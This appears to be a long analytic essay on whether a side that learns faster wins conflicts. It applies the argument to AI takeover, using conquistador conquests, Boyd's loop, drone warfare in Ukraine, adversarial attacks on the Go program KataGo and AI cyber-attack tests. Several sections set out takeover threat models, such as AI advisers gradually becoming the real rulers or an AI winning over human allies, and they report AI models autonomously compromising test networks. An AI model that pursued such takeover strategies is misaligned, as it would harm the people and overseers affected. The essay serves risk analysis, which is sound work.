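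Unlike a Stone Age genius, an AI system begins with a large part of human culture, because its training data include much of what people have written down over thousands of years. Copies of the system can also pool what they learn. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If cultural learning made people powerful, the comparison with chimpanzees may be more worrying than it is on the individual account. In the discussion of *AGI Safety From First Principles*, Ngo wrote that standard arguments about AI risk ignore the fact that people became smart through cultural evolution, and that he expects the abilities of advanced systems to depend heavily on how they interact and learn from one another.

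A skill survives much longer when learners copy it more accurately. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo cites work on this by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes after an average of ten attempts. At 95% it comes after 20, and at 99.9% after 1,000. Software can copy a trained model almost perfectly, so AI systems need not lose skills as the Tasmanians may have. In Henrich's formula, α falls to zero, but so does β, because identical copies do not vary. A million of them would keep everything they knew but would discover something new only if some of them tried different things.

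The cultural explanation also weakens the analogy. Chimpanzees had no access to what people knew, and couldn't read their books, copy their weapons or hire them as advisers. But people already have the culture that an AI learns from, and can often read and use what it discovers. An AI would gain a comparable advantage only if it built up a large body of knowledge that its opponents could not obtain or understand. Grace sees no reason to expect this of systems only moderately more capable than people, just as an ordinary household wouldn't try to develop its own private technology instead of selling its labour. A state with a secret weapons programme, however, might have good reason to keep what its systems learned to itself.

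Written culture also doesn't contain everything people know. Grace notes that people also learn by copying habits and by using objects that embody knowledge, such as a factory whose owner could not explain how every part works. Burke and Wills had the right plant and knew it was food, but probably missed something about how to prepare it. An AI trained on text could have the same trouble with a craft or an industrial process that nobody has fully written down. It could learn these if people let it watch, ask questions and practise, but it would depend on their cooperation.

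### What evolution was selecting for

Some writers use the same comparison to predict how quickly AI will improve. Modest changes to an ape's brain over a few million years, a short time in evolution, led to spaceflight. By analogy, modest changes to an AI system might suddenly make it far more powerful than its predecessors.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's objection that evolution selected apes for leaving more descendants, not for technological power. Skill at science or at accumulating culture did little for a chimpanzee's chances of reproducing, and passing on knowledge helps the group more than the individual who teaches. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but there was little selection for them. When circumstances changed and those skills began to help individuals reproduce, they could improve very quickly. AI developers, however,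 try to make every generation of systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements early and usefulness to grow more steadily.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended this argument in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with an imagined example. Suppose he spends years learning physics, then needs abstract algebra for his research and picks it up quickly because he already knows so much mathematics. Anyone who looked only at his algebra would see a sudden leap, but only because he had spent the earlier years learning physics and hadn't been trying to learn algebra.

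Ngo finds Christiano's objection plausible but far from conclusive. One reason is that culture may be of little use to a species until its members can copy one another accurately or live in large groups. In that case, there would have been a sudden jump even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. Ngo gave a 40% chance that this is the main reason other animals lack advanced culture, a 45% chance that the main reason is that evolution did not select for it directly, and a 15% chance that it is that cultural skills are too complex for other animals to acquire.

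He also doubts that AI developers will always notice simple, powerful improvements. Many researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also tend to train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to others, so important abilities may again appear as a by-product. Shah replied that Christiano can be right even if developers are not brilliant, as long as they keep selecting systems for usefulness, which evolution never selected for.

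Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same history, which is that a small change in design can bring a huge range of skills at once, whatever the designer had in mind. Evolution shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, and the same brains could later build nuclear power plants. Christiano's objection makes the human case only weak evidence that AI will develop in the same way, but it does not rule out Yudkowsky's claim.

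Recent results partly support both sides. The best score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to more than 60% in six months, so a particular learning skill can improve suddenly even when developers are working on it. But Christiano's claim was about usefulness, and OpenAI's model did not become 60 times as useful or powerful in those six months.

Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, points out another difference between human evolution and AI training. Each person is born with almost no knowledge, and most of what they learn disappears when they die. Evolution makes only small changes to the genes from one generation to the next. Culture brought an enormous improvement because it let each generation build on what the last had learned. AI training does not start again from nothing after every small adjustment, so an invention like culture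 would have much less loss to prevent. But models with fixed weights still lose much of what they learn in use, and a reliable way of keeping and combining those lessons might produce a smaller jump of the same kind.

Christiano's objection is about how fast AI will improve, and it does not imply that AI will remain weak. Ngo notes that even the steady progress Christiano predicts is much faster than most people expect. But if progress is steady, a new system's rivals would include people using AI that is almost as good, whereas chimpanzees had no allies nearly as capable as humans.

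## What do conquests and wars show about the side that adapts faster?

Wars between people are a closer analogy for a contest with AI than human dominance over chimpanzees, because both sides can learn, recruit allies and copy weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, examined three of the most lopsided examples, all from the early 1500s, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argues that they count against the view, which he attributes to people such as Christiano and Grace, that an actor would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. In each conquest, a small force won great power with only modestly better technology, little initial knowledge of the region and a good deal of infighting.

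### Three small armies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés gathered allies on his way inland, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and the city fell that August.

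In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. At Cajamarca that November, they ambushed Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war. They took him prisoner and killed at least 2,000 of his attendants without any Spanish deaths. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom, executed Atahualpa anyway and occupied Cusco, the capital, a year after the ambush. He then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cusco.

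Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and more support from home than the other two. From 1506 he set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the main ports. He took Goa in 1510 and, in 1511, Malacca, a city-state with a much bigger army than his. In several battles his enemies also had more cannon. He failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to his rivals, although Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan by then.

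### What Lanchester's law leaves out

A model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War makes such victories look impossible. Suppose a small force of S soldiers fights a large one of L. Each soldier in the small force puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier in the large one puts *b* out of action:

Small force's losses per hour = b × L

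Large force's losses per hour = a × S

It follows that a × S² − b × L² stays the same throughout the battle, so whichever side has the larger term at the start wins. The small force wins only if a ÷ b is greater than (L ÷ S)². If it is outnumbered ten to one, each of its soldiers must be more than a hundred times as effective as an enemy soldier. The ratio is squared because the larger force fires ten times as many shots and also spreads the incoming shots over ten times as many people.

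By this "square law", each of Cortés's original 500 men would have needed to be 25,600 times as effective as an Aztec warrior to beat 80,000 of them, the lowest estimate of the number defending Tenochtitlan.

The square law fits battles fought with rifles on an open plain, where everyone can shoot at everyone else. When men fight with swords on a narrow causeway, most of the larger army has to wait its turn. If the battle amounts to a series of single combats, a force outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers who are only ten times as effective. Even under the square law, a force whose soldiers are a little more than ten times as effective can beat ten armies of its own size if it fights them one after another. Armies also rarely fight to the last man. After the ambush at Cajamarca, Atahualpa's army outside the town backed away.

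Records of real battles fit the law poorly. In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, Fain (1977) examined 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. The ratio of forces predicted the winner poorly, and fitting Lanchester's equations to the casualties implied, oddly, that troops become deadlier as their numbers fall. An earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905 had found the same. The fit improved when Fain replaced headcounts with estimates of combat power that accounted for terrain, defensive positions, morale and leadership.

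For the conquests, the most important factor the law leaves out is recruitment. By the lowest estimates for both sides, about 81,000 people attacked Tenochtitlan and 80,000 defended it. By the highest, Cortés's side needed to be only 2.2 times as effective on average. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. Each victory brings in allies who help with the next, so a conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. An account of the conquests therefore has to explain why so many people joined.

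### Allies, disease and steel

The state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Its people first fought the Spaniards, then allied with them. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, knowledge of the country and shelter after the retreat of 1520. They misjudged what would follow. Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the states they dominated and otherwise left them alone, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, its author, the historian Matthew Restall, regards the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

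Matthew Barnett argued in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Indigenous Americans had no immunity to smallpox, which reached central Mexico in 1520 and may have killed 40% of the Aztecs. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor and his heir in the 1520s, and Atahualpa won the civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have appeared to face impossible odds. Barnett answered that when a society loses most of its people and leaders, the survivors can no longer act together, so the society is weakened by more than the loss in numbers.

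The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, since Cortés had seized the emperor and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived. Peru supports Barnett, because without the disease and civil war that preceded his conquest, Pizarro might have faced a united empire under an experienced ruler. Neither disease nor civil war explains Afonso's victories.

Others give more credit to weapons. The military historian Bret Devereaux, quoted by another reader, argued that any one of horses, steel, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would probably have been enough. He thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic, and that no other ships in the Indian Ocean could match Portuguese warships. Kokotajlo agrees that technology was essential but does not think it was overwhelming. Many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth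 armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and they were nearly annihilated several times. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

### What learning contributed

Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill, which the invaders had gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. The Aztecs and Inca had never faced invaders from overseas. He presumes that Pizarro also learned from Cortés, since both took an emperor hostage.

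Covey's *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* traces the tactic of capturing a ruler to an older source than Cortés. Knights in medieval Spain captured nobles for ransom, and Pizarro's men knew ballads about it. Charles V's Spanish forces had captured the king of France in 1525, and the pope had surrendered to Charles's soldiers in 1527. Spaniards in Panama, where Pizarro had lived for about two decades, had long made a habit of seizing local chiefs. The example of Cortés may have encouraged Pizarro, but he did not need it to think of the idea.

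Pizarro brought this knowledge with him, whatever its source, so the hostage-taking is better evidence for the value of a lead in skill than for the value of learning quickly. The conquistadors also learned on the spot. Cortés soon discovered that many towns resented Aztec rule, but he depended on local people to tell him and on interpreters, above all a Nahua woman called Malintzin.

The Aztecs and Inca also adapted to the Spanish. During the siege of Tenochtitlan, Aztec warriors fixed captured Spanish swords to long poles for use against horses, and drove stakes into the lake bed to stop Spanish boats. Manco's Inca soldiers trapped cavalry in narrow valleys and rolled boulders down on them. But by then smallpox had weakened the Aztecs, many of their neighbours had turned on them, and the Inca had lost their capital. The earlier Inca ruler Atahualpa had little time to adapt, because he first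 met Spaniards the day before they captured him.

Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he picked his cases for their success, saying that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation cannot be a coincidence. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after a short search. But a search for successful conquerors will leave out those who failed. At his later talk, when asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

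Two of the failures are especially useful for comparison. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four came back. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men. He took one chief after another hostage, as he had seen Pizarro do, and one of the hostages led him into an ambush. De Soto and about half of his men died, and the expedition conquered nothing. It had horses, steel and first-hand experience of Pizarro's ambush, but the region had no emperor whose capture could give it control of a whole country.

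The conquests therefore support a narrower claim than Kokotajlo's. A small group with a modest lead can take over a large state if the state is already divided and a few people at the top control it. This still matters for AI because Christiano's comparison of a project's resources with the world's assumes that the world's resources stay on the other side, whereas in Mexico some local resources went over to the invaders. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers gradually become the real rulers. Such an AI would need many people to think they were better off on its side, but it would not need miraculous weapons.

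### Peoples who learned in time

The Spaniards began settling the land of the Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, in about 1550. Lautaro, a young Mapuche prisoner, worked as a groom for the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. He learned how the Spaniards fought and what their horses could do, then escaped. At Tucapel in 1553 he sent groups of warriors against Valdivia one after another, so that fresh men kept facing tired horses. They killed Valdivia and all the Spaniards with him. The Mapuche later bred horses and built their own cavalry. In 1598 they killed another governor, and over the next few years destroyed or emptied the seven Spanish towns south of the Biobío river. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until Chile conquered them in the 1880s.

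The Mapuche had other advantages besides learning. They had no single ruler to capture and no capital to occupy, so they could keep fighting after losing a battle, or even a leader as able as Lautaro. Spain also had more to gain from the silver of Peru and Mexico than from a long war in the forests of Chile.

Japan faced a much larger gap in technology. In 1853 an American squadron sailed into what is now Tokyo Bay and demanded that the country open its ports. Ten years later, British ships bombarded Kagoshima, a city in the Satsuma domain. Satsuma bought modern weapons and helped overthrow the shogun. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, sent many of its leaders abroad to study, hired foreign engineers and officers, and introduced conscription and compulsory schooling. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. China had bought modern weapons too, including two battleships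 larger than any ship in Japan's fleet, so access to the same technology didn't guarantee that a country would learn to use it well.

People can learn from an invader much more easily if they survive the first attack. The Mapuche and the Japanese each took about 50 years to go from their first serious encounter to their greatest victory. The Aztecs lost their capital in just over two years, and the Inca lost theirs in about 18 months.

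### Boyd's loop

The best-known theory of why the faster side should win comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military strategist. In briefings he gave from the 1970s to the 1990s, he described fighting as a loop in which each side observes the situation, orients (works out what it means), decides and acts. Suppose one commander completes the loop in two hours and the other takes six. By the time the slower commander's order takes effect, the faster one has acted three times, and the order responds to a situation that no longer exists. If this goes on, the slower side understands less and less of the situation, until it panics or collapses.

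Boyd thought orientation was the most important part, because people's training, culture and experience determine what they make of the facts. Atahualpa, for example, had exchanged messages with Pizarro for weeks, so he did not lack information. Covey explains that Atahualpa offered the Spaniards maize beer, an Inca sign that they were now his subjects, and came to meet them with an unarmed escort. He needed to learn that he had misjudged the Spaniards, and deciding faster would not have helped him.

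Boyd drew heavily on the air war in Korea, where American F-86 pilots claimed to have shot down about ten MiG-15s for every plane they lost. He credited the F-86's better visibility and quicker controls, which let its pilots observe and act sooner. Later estimates of the ratio are much lower, and close to even against Soviet pilots. Differences in training may explain much of the remaining American advantage. Critics such as the retired British officer Jim Storr also doubt that commanders make decisions in cycles. Thousands of people in a large army decide different things at once, and some of the best decisions are made by waiting.

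Speed also matters less against an opponent who can survive early defeats. In 1940 the German army defeated France in six weeks, largely by moving faster than French commanders could respond. In 1941 it surrounded whole Soviet armies in a similar way, but the Soviet Union had enough land, people and factories to survive and learn, and by 1944 the Red Army was surrounding German armies.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

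In Ukraine, both armies learn quickly. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces how drones near the front line changed from 2022 to 2025.

| When | New weapon | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Shop-bought Ukrainian drones that spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away | Truck-mounted jammers, which Ukraine partly overcame with amplifiers and better antennas |
| Early 2023 | Attack drones that pilots steer by live video | Jammers weighing as little as 1 kg |
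| 2024 | Drones that pilots control through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect | Guns, physical barriers and drones that hunt other drones |
| 2025 | Drones that find and follow targets using AI | Ground robots that defend themselves using AI |

In the war in Ukraine, drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025. Soldiers now move in groups of two or three because larger groups attract attacks. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons can be out of date within weeks.

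Estimates of how long each cycle takes vary. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert cited by the research organisation CEPA, put it at between two weeks and three months. The record of the Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, allows a more precise check. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), told the US Congress that the shell's hit rate fell from 70% to 6% after six weeks of Russian jamming, and that new weapons work at their best for only about two weeks. Ukrainian researchers who studied nearly 3,000 of the shells found a slower decline. According to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, the share of confirmed hits fell from 55% to 6% between January and August 2023. Even on that slower estimate, Russia made an expensive weapon almost useless in well under a year.

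The first side to think of something hasn't always gained the most from it. Ukraine began experimenting with fibre-optic drones in 2022 but had trouble making them in large numbers. Russia saw the idea and rapidly increased production from November 2024. The two sides then adapted the drones differently. The cable unwinds from a hollow spool, which Russian engineers fill with explosives and Ukrainian engineers use for electronics (Wiggins, 2026).

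All this learning has not produced a decisive victory on land. Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi, in the autumn of 2026, was one of the year's successes. Its soldiers credit a new tactic, which they are keeping secret so they can reuse it. But according to Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026), preparations began in May, and the advance was 10 to 15 kilometres deep, typical for this stage of the war. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had failed to break through by early December.

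One reason is that using an advantage takes longer than countering it. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* explains that attacking troops advance faster than supplies can reach them, so they lose momentum and the defenders have time to organise a new line. If an offensive takes five months to prepare and a countermeasure takes two, a new weapon will often have lost its advantage before the troops are ready to exploit it.

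At sea, by contrast, faster adaptation brought Ukraine a lasting result, because its goal was limited and Russia's losses were hard to replace. Ukraine had almost no navy, but its explosive drone boats and missiles pushed back Russia's much stronger Black Sea Fleet and secured Ukraine's export routes. Kostiuk and colleagues note that this did not give Ukraine control of the sea. Ukraine only had to make the sea too dangerous for Russian ships, and Russia could not easily replace the ones it lost because Turkey had closed the straits to warships from outside the Black Sea.

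The war in Ukraine is strong evidence about opponents who learn at similar speeds. Both armies depend on Chinese components, capture each other's equipment and copy what works. The war is much weaker evidence about unequal learners. Suppose one side needed six weeks to counter a new weapon and the other needed two days. Each of the faster side's inventions would be useful for 21 times as long as each of its opponent's. An advantage that large, which no modern war has tested, might last long enough for an offensive.

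Kostiuk and colleagues expect the advantage to go to whoever first uses AI to coordinate drones, robots and artillery on a large scale. So far, AI has mostly helped people analyse information and guide weapons over the last stretch to a target, while people decide whether to kill. If only one side had AI that could invent countermeasures in days, Ukraine's stalemate would be a poor guide to what followed. If both sides had it, the only effect might be that each new weapon became obsolete sooner.

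## What happens when AI systems face opponents that learn?

Researchers can run the same game thousands of times and change one thing, such as whether a player can learn between rounds, which they can't do with a war. Contests between AI systems and other players are therefore some of the cleanest evidence on whether the better learner wins. In some of them, a much weaker player beat a superhuman program by studying it.

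### AlphaZero's unlimited practice

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero went from random moves to outplaying the leading chess program, Stockfish, in four hours. It started with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, whereas human experts had refined programs like Stockfish for decades (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The same method took less than two hours to overtake the best program at shogi (Japanese chess), and eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at Go.

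AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network gave every possible move a probability and estimated who would win. The program then searched ahead through the most promising moves, which usually produced a better choice than the network alone. Training adjusted the network's probabilities to match that better choice and its estimate to match the final result of the game. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

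In its full training run, AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. The practice conditions were also ideal because AlphaZero could compute from the rules exactly what each move would do, every game had a clear result, and its opponent was always as good as it was. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong, although each type of game needed a separately trained copy.

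AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. The match allowed exactly one minute per move, which did not suit Stockfish. In a fairer match of 1,000 games, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. Stockfish could not learn from these defeats, so any adaptation had to come from its developers, who added a neural network in 2020.

### How a poor Go player beat a superhuman one

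KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs purely to beat it. Their method had four main parts:

1. The attacking program plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which learns nothing from them.
2. When it plans ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by consulting KataGo's own network. It can ask about any position but cannot see the weights.
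3. It trains only on its own moves, because its purpose is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. It starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones that look further ahead.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

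So the researchers trained a second attacker against the version with the rule. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often its estimate fell only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72%.

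Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, because it had learned a lot about one opponent but little about the game.

People could use the same trick. The attacking program had needed a vast number of games to find the weakness, but Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned it by studying the program's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

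### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions like those the attack produced. By May 2023, the original attacker rarely won. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo, it won 47% of games with a slight variation of the same attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the KataGo developers' repairs and two other defences, and trained new attackers against each. In the results below, the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

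| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's extra practice, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers still won by capturing rings. People find the variations easy to recognise and defend against, but the programs responded to each one almost as if it were new. Another attacker found a different weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

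The first two defences did help, since attackers won less often against them than before. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any one attack took little computing power once they knew about it. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. But the defender had to stop every attack, because a single one that worked was enough to beat it. The researchers suggest that a defender which kept learning during the contest might do better. None of the programs they tested could do that, so an attacker could keep repeating a winning trick.

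The KataGo results are good evidence that learning can matter more than skill, because the side that learned about its opponent beat a far more skilled side that could not learn. They are equally good evidence that a superhuman system is not necessarily safe from people. An AI that was better than its opponents at almost everything could still have a weakness that they could find and exploit.

### Four days against the public

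In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Players see only part of the map and must coordinate in real time. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, learned mainly by playing against itself, for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

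A few days later, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says the aim was to see whether creative or unusual play could beat the system consistently. Over four days, OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42. This record slightly overstates its performance, because OpenAI counted games that the human team abandoned as wins for the AI.

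Only 29 teams beat the system, so 13 of the 42 victories went to teams that had already beaten it. Some teams had apparently found methods they could repeat. The system's overall win rate of 99.4% doesn't show this, because it is an average over thousands of teams, most of which had no time to study the system. In a conflict, the relevant measure is how a system performs against the opponent that has studied it most.

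The system's style had already changed a lot during training. Early versions relied on large group fights and could not recover if the other team avoided them, but later ones learned to gather resources when they were behind. Four days was too short to show whether the public would have found more weaknesses or whether further training would have removed them.

### Chess without a queen

Christiano objects that a small project attempting a takeover would start with a tiny share of the world's resources. Chess games in which one side starts without some of its pieces are one way to measure how much skill can make up for having fewer resources.

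Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built using AlphaZero's method, has special versions for games it starts with missing pieces. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, these versions trained against networks that imitate human players. An ordinary chess program evaluates its moves against perfect replies, so without a queen it rates every move as losing. The special versions account for human mistakes and keep the position complicated enough to produce them.

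Chess players have ratings, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results for games in which the program started without one of its two rooks:

| Time for each player | Opponents' average rating | Program's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 2714 (grandmasters in the world's top 50) | 39 | 11 | 9 |
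| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 2166 (mostly strong amateurs and masters) | 18 | 8 | 5 |

The program did about as well against some of the world's best players in short games as it did against much weaker players in long ones. It moved quickly in both, so the extra thinking time probably explains most of why the weaker players got similar results. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, estimates that in long games a player rated about 2400 would break even against the program when it starts without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would do so when it starts without a knight.

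Even with an extra rook, people had to play very accurately to win. Nobody won a long game with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost despite scoring above 90%.

Kaufman also offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 games in which the program gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, managed this with three minutes each and an extra second per move. He lost on his first day but won by 20 points to 14 overall. He said earlier practice against the version without a queen had helped. The program itself assumes a fixed level of opponent and does not adapt to whoever is playing, although its developers update it often.

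These results support the idea that superior skill can overcome a real disadvantage, especially when the other side has to hurry. Acting first also helps. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman estimated that when the program played without its queen, a person needed a rating of 2767 to break even if the program moved first and 2607 if it moved second.

But the disadvantage is small compared with the one Christiano has in mind. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five, each side starts with pieces worth 39 pawns, not counting the king. Without its queen, the program still has 77% of its opponent's strength. A project with a thousandth of its opponents' resources would be more like a player with a king and one pawn against a full set of pieces, who would lose to any competent opponent, however skilled the player was. Chess also resembles the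 Inca empire more than the Mapuche, since trapping one king ends the game however many pieces his side has left.

### A network that nobody was defending

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

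AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that, without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

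No defenders were active during the test, so nobody was watching for an intruder, and nobody could shut the models out or change the network once an attack had begun. Like the frozen copies of KataGo, the network could be hard to beat but could not respond to its opponent. A set-up error also gave the models a head start, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions.

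The result is still strong evidence that AI can quickly acquire a skill that matters in conflict. AI systems went from occasional success on a weak network to complete success on a much stronger one in less than eight months. Most companies could not afford a security team that watches everything. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

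Against active defenders, a model would also have to avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of breaking into real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category. On tasks that test evasion, however, Astra was hardly better than Sol, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

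### When the other side fights back

CyberArena, a test from autumn 2026, includes active defenders. Two AI agents each run a set of online services and have to protect them while attacking the other's. A match has three rounds of 20 minutes. New targets appear in each round, but repairs from earlier rounds remain, so an attack that worked once may not work again. Agents earn points for capturing the other side's secret codes, protecting their own and keeping their services running. The points for keeping services running stop agents from defending themselves by switching everything off.

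机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) reports on 466 matches between 12 systems. Three models could solve the same 30 tasks when they worked alone against targets that did not respond. In matches using those tasks, the three captured the codes 52%, 37% and 35% of the time by the third round. Some of that drop comes from the opponents' repairs, and some probably from having to attack and defend at once with little time.

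GPT-5.6 Sol came first overall and was quick to defend itself. In the first round, it typically made its first repair after 2.3 minutes, while the other systems took between 3.9 and 12.3 minutes. After losing a code, it lost a code again in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the other systems.

In one match, Sol captured Claude Opus 4.8's code within 42 seconds and repaired its own service half a minute later. Opus independently found the same flaw and two variations on it, but it held all three repairs and installed them together after almost 19 minutes, long after it had lost the code. Opus captured nothing in that match. It may have understood the problem at least as well as Sol, but it acted too late, much like the slower commander in Boyd's theory.

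Defenders appeared to have an advantage in an earlier test. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 matches between AI teams, 12 of which ended in draws, most often because neither team captured anything. The teams repaired flaws in 54% of cases and gained a first foothold in the other side's system in only 28%. The defenders' advantage disappeared when success also required keeping their services running and blocking every attack.

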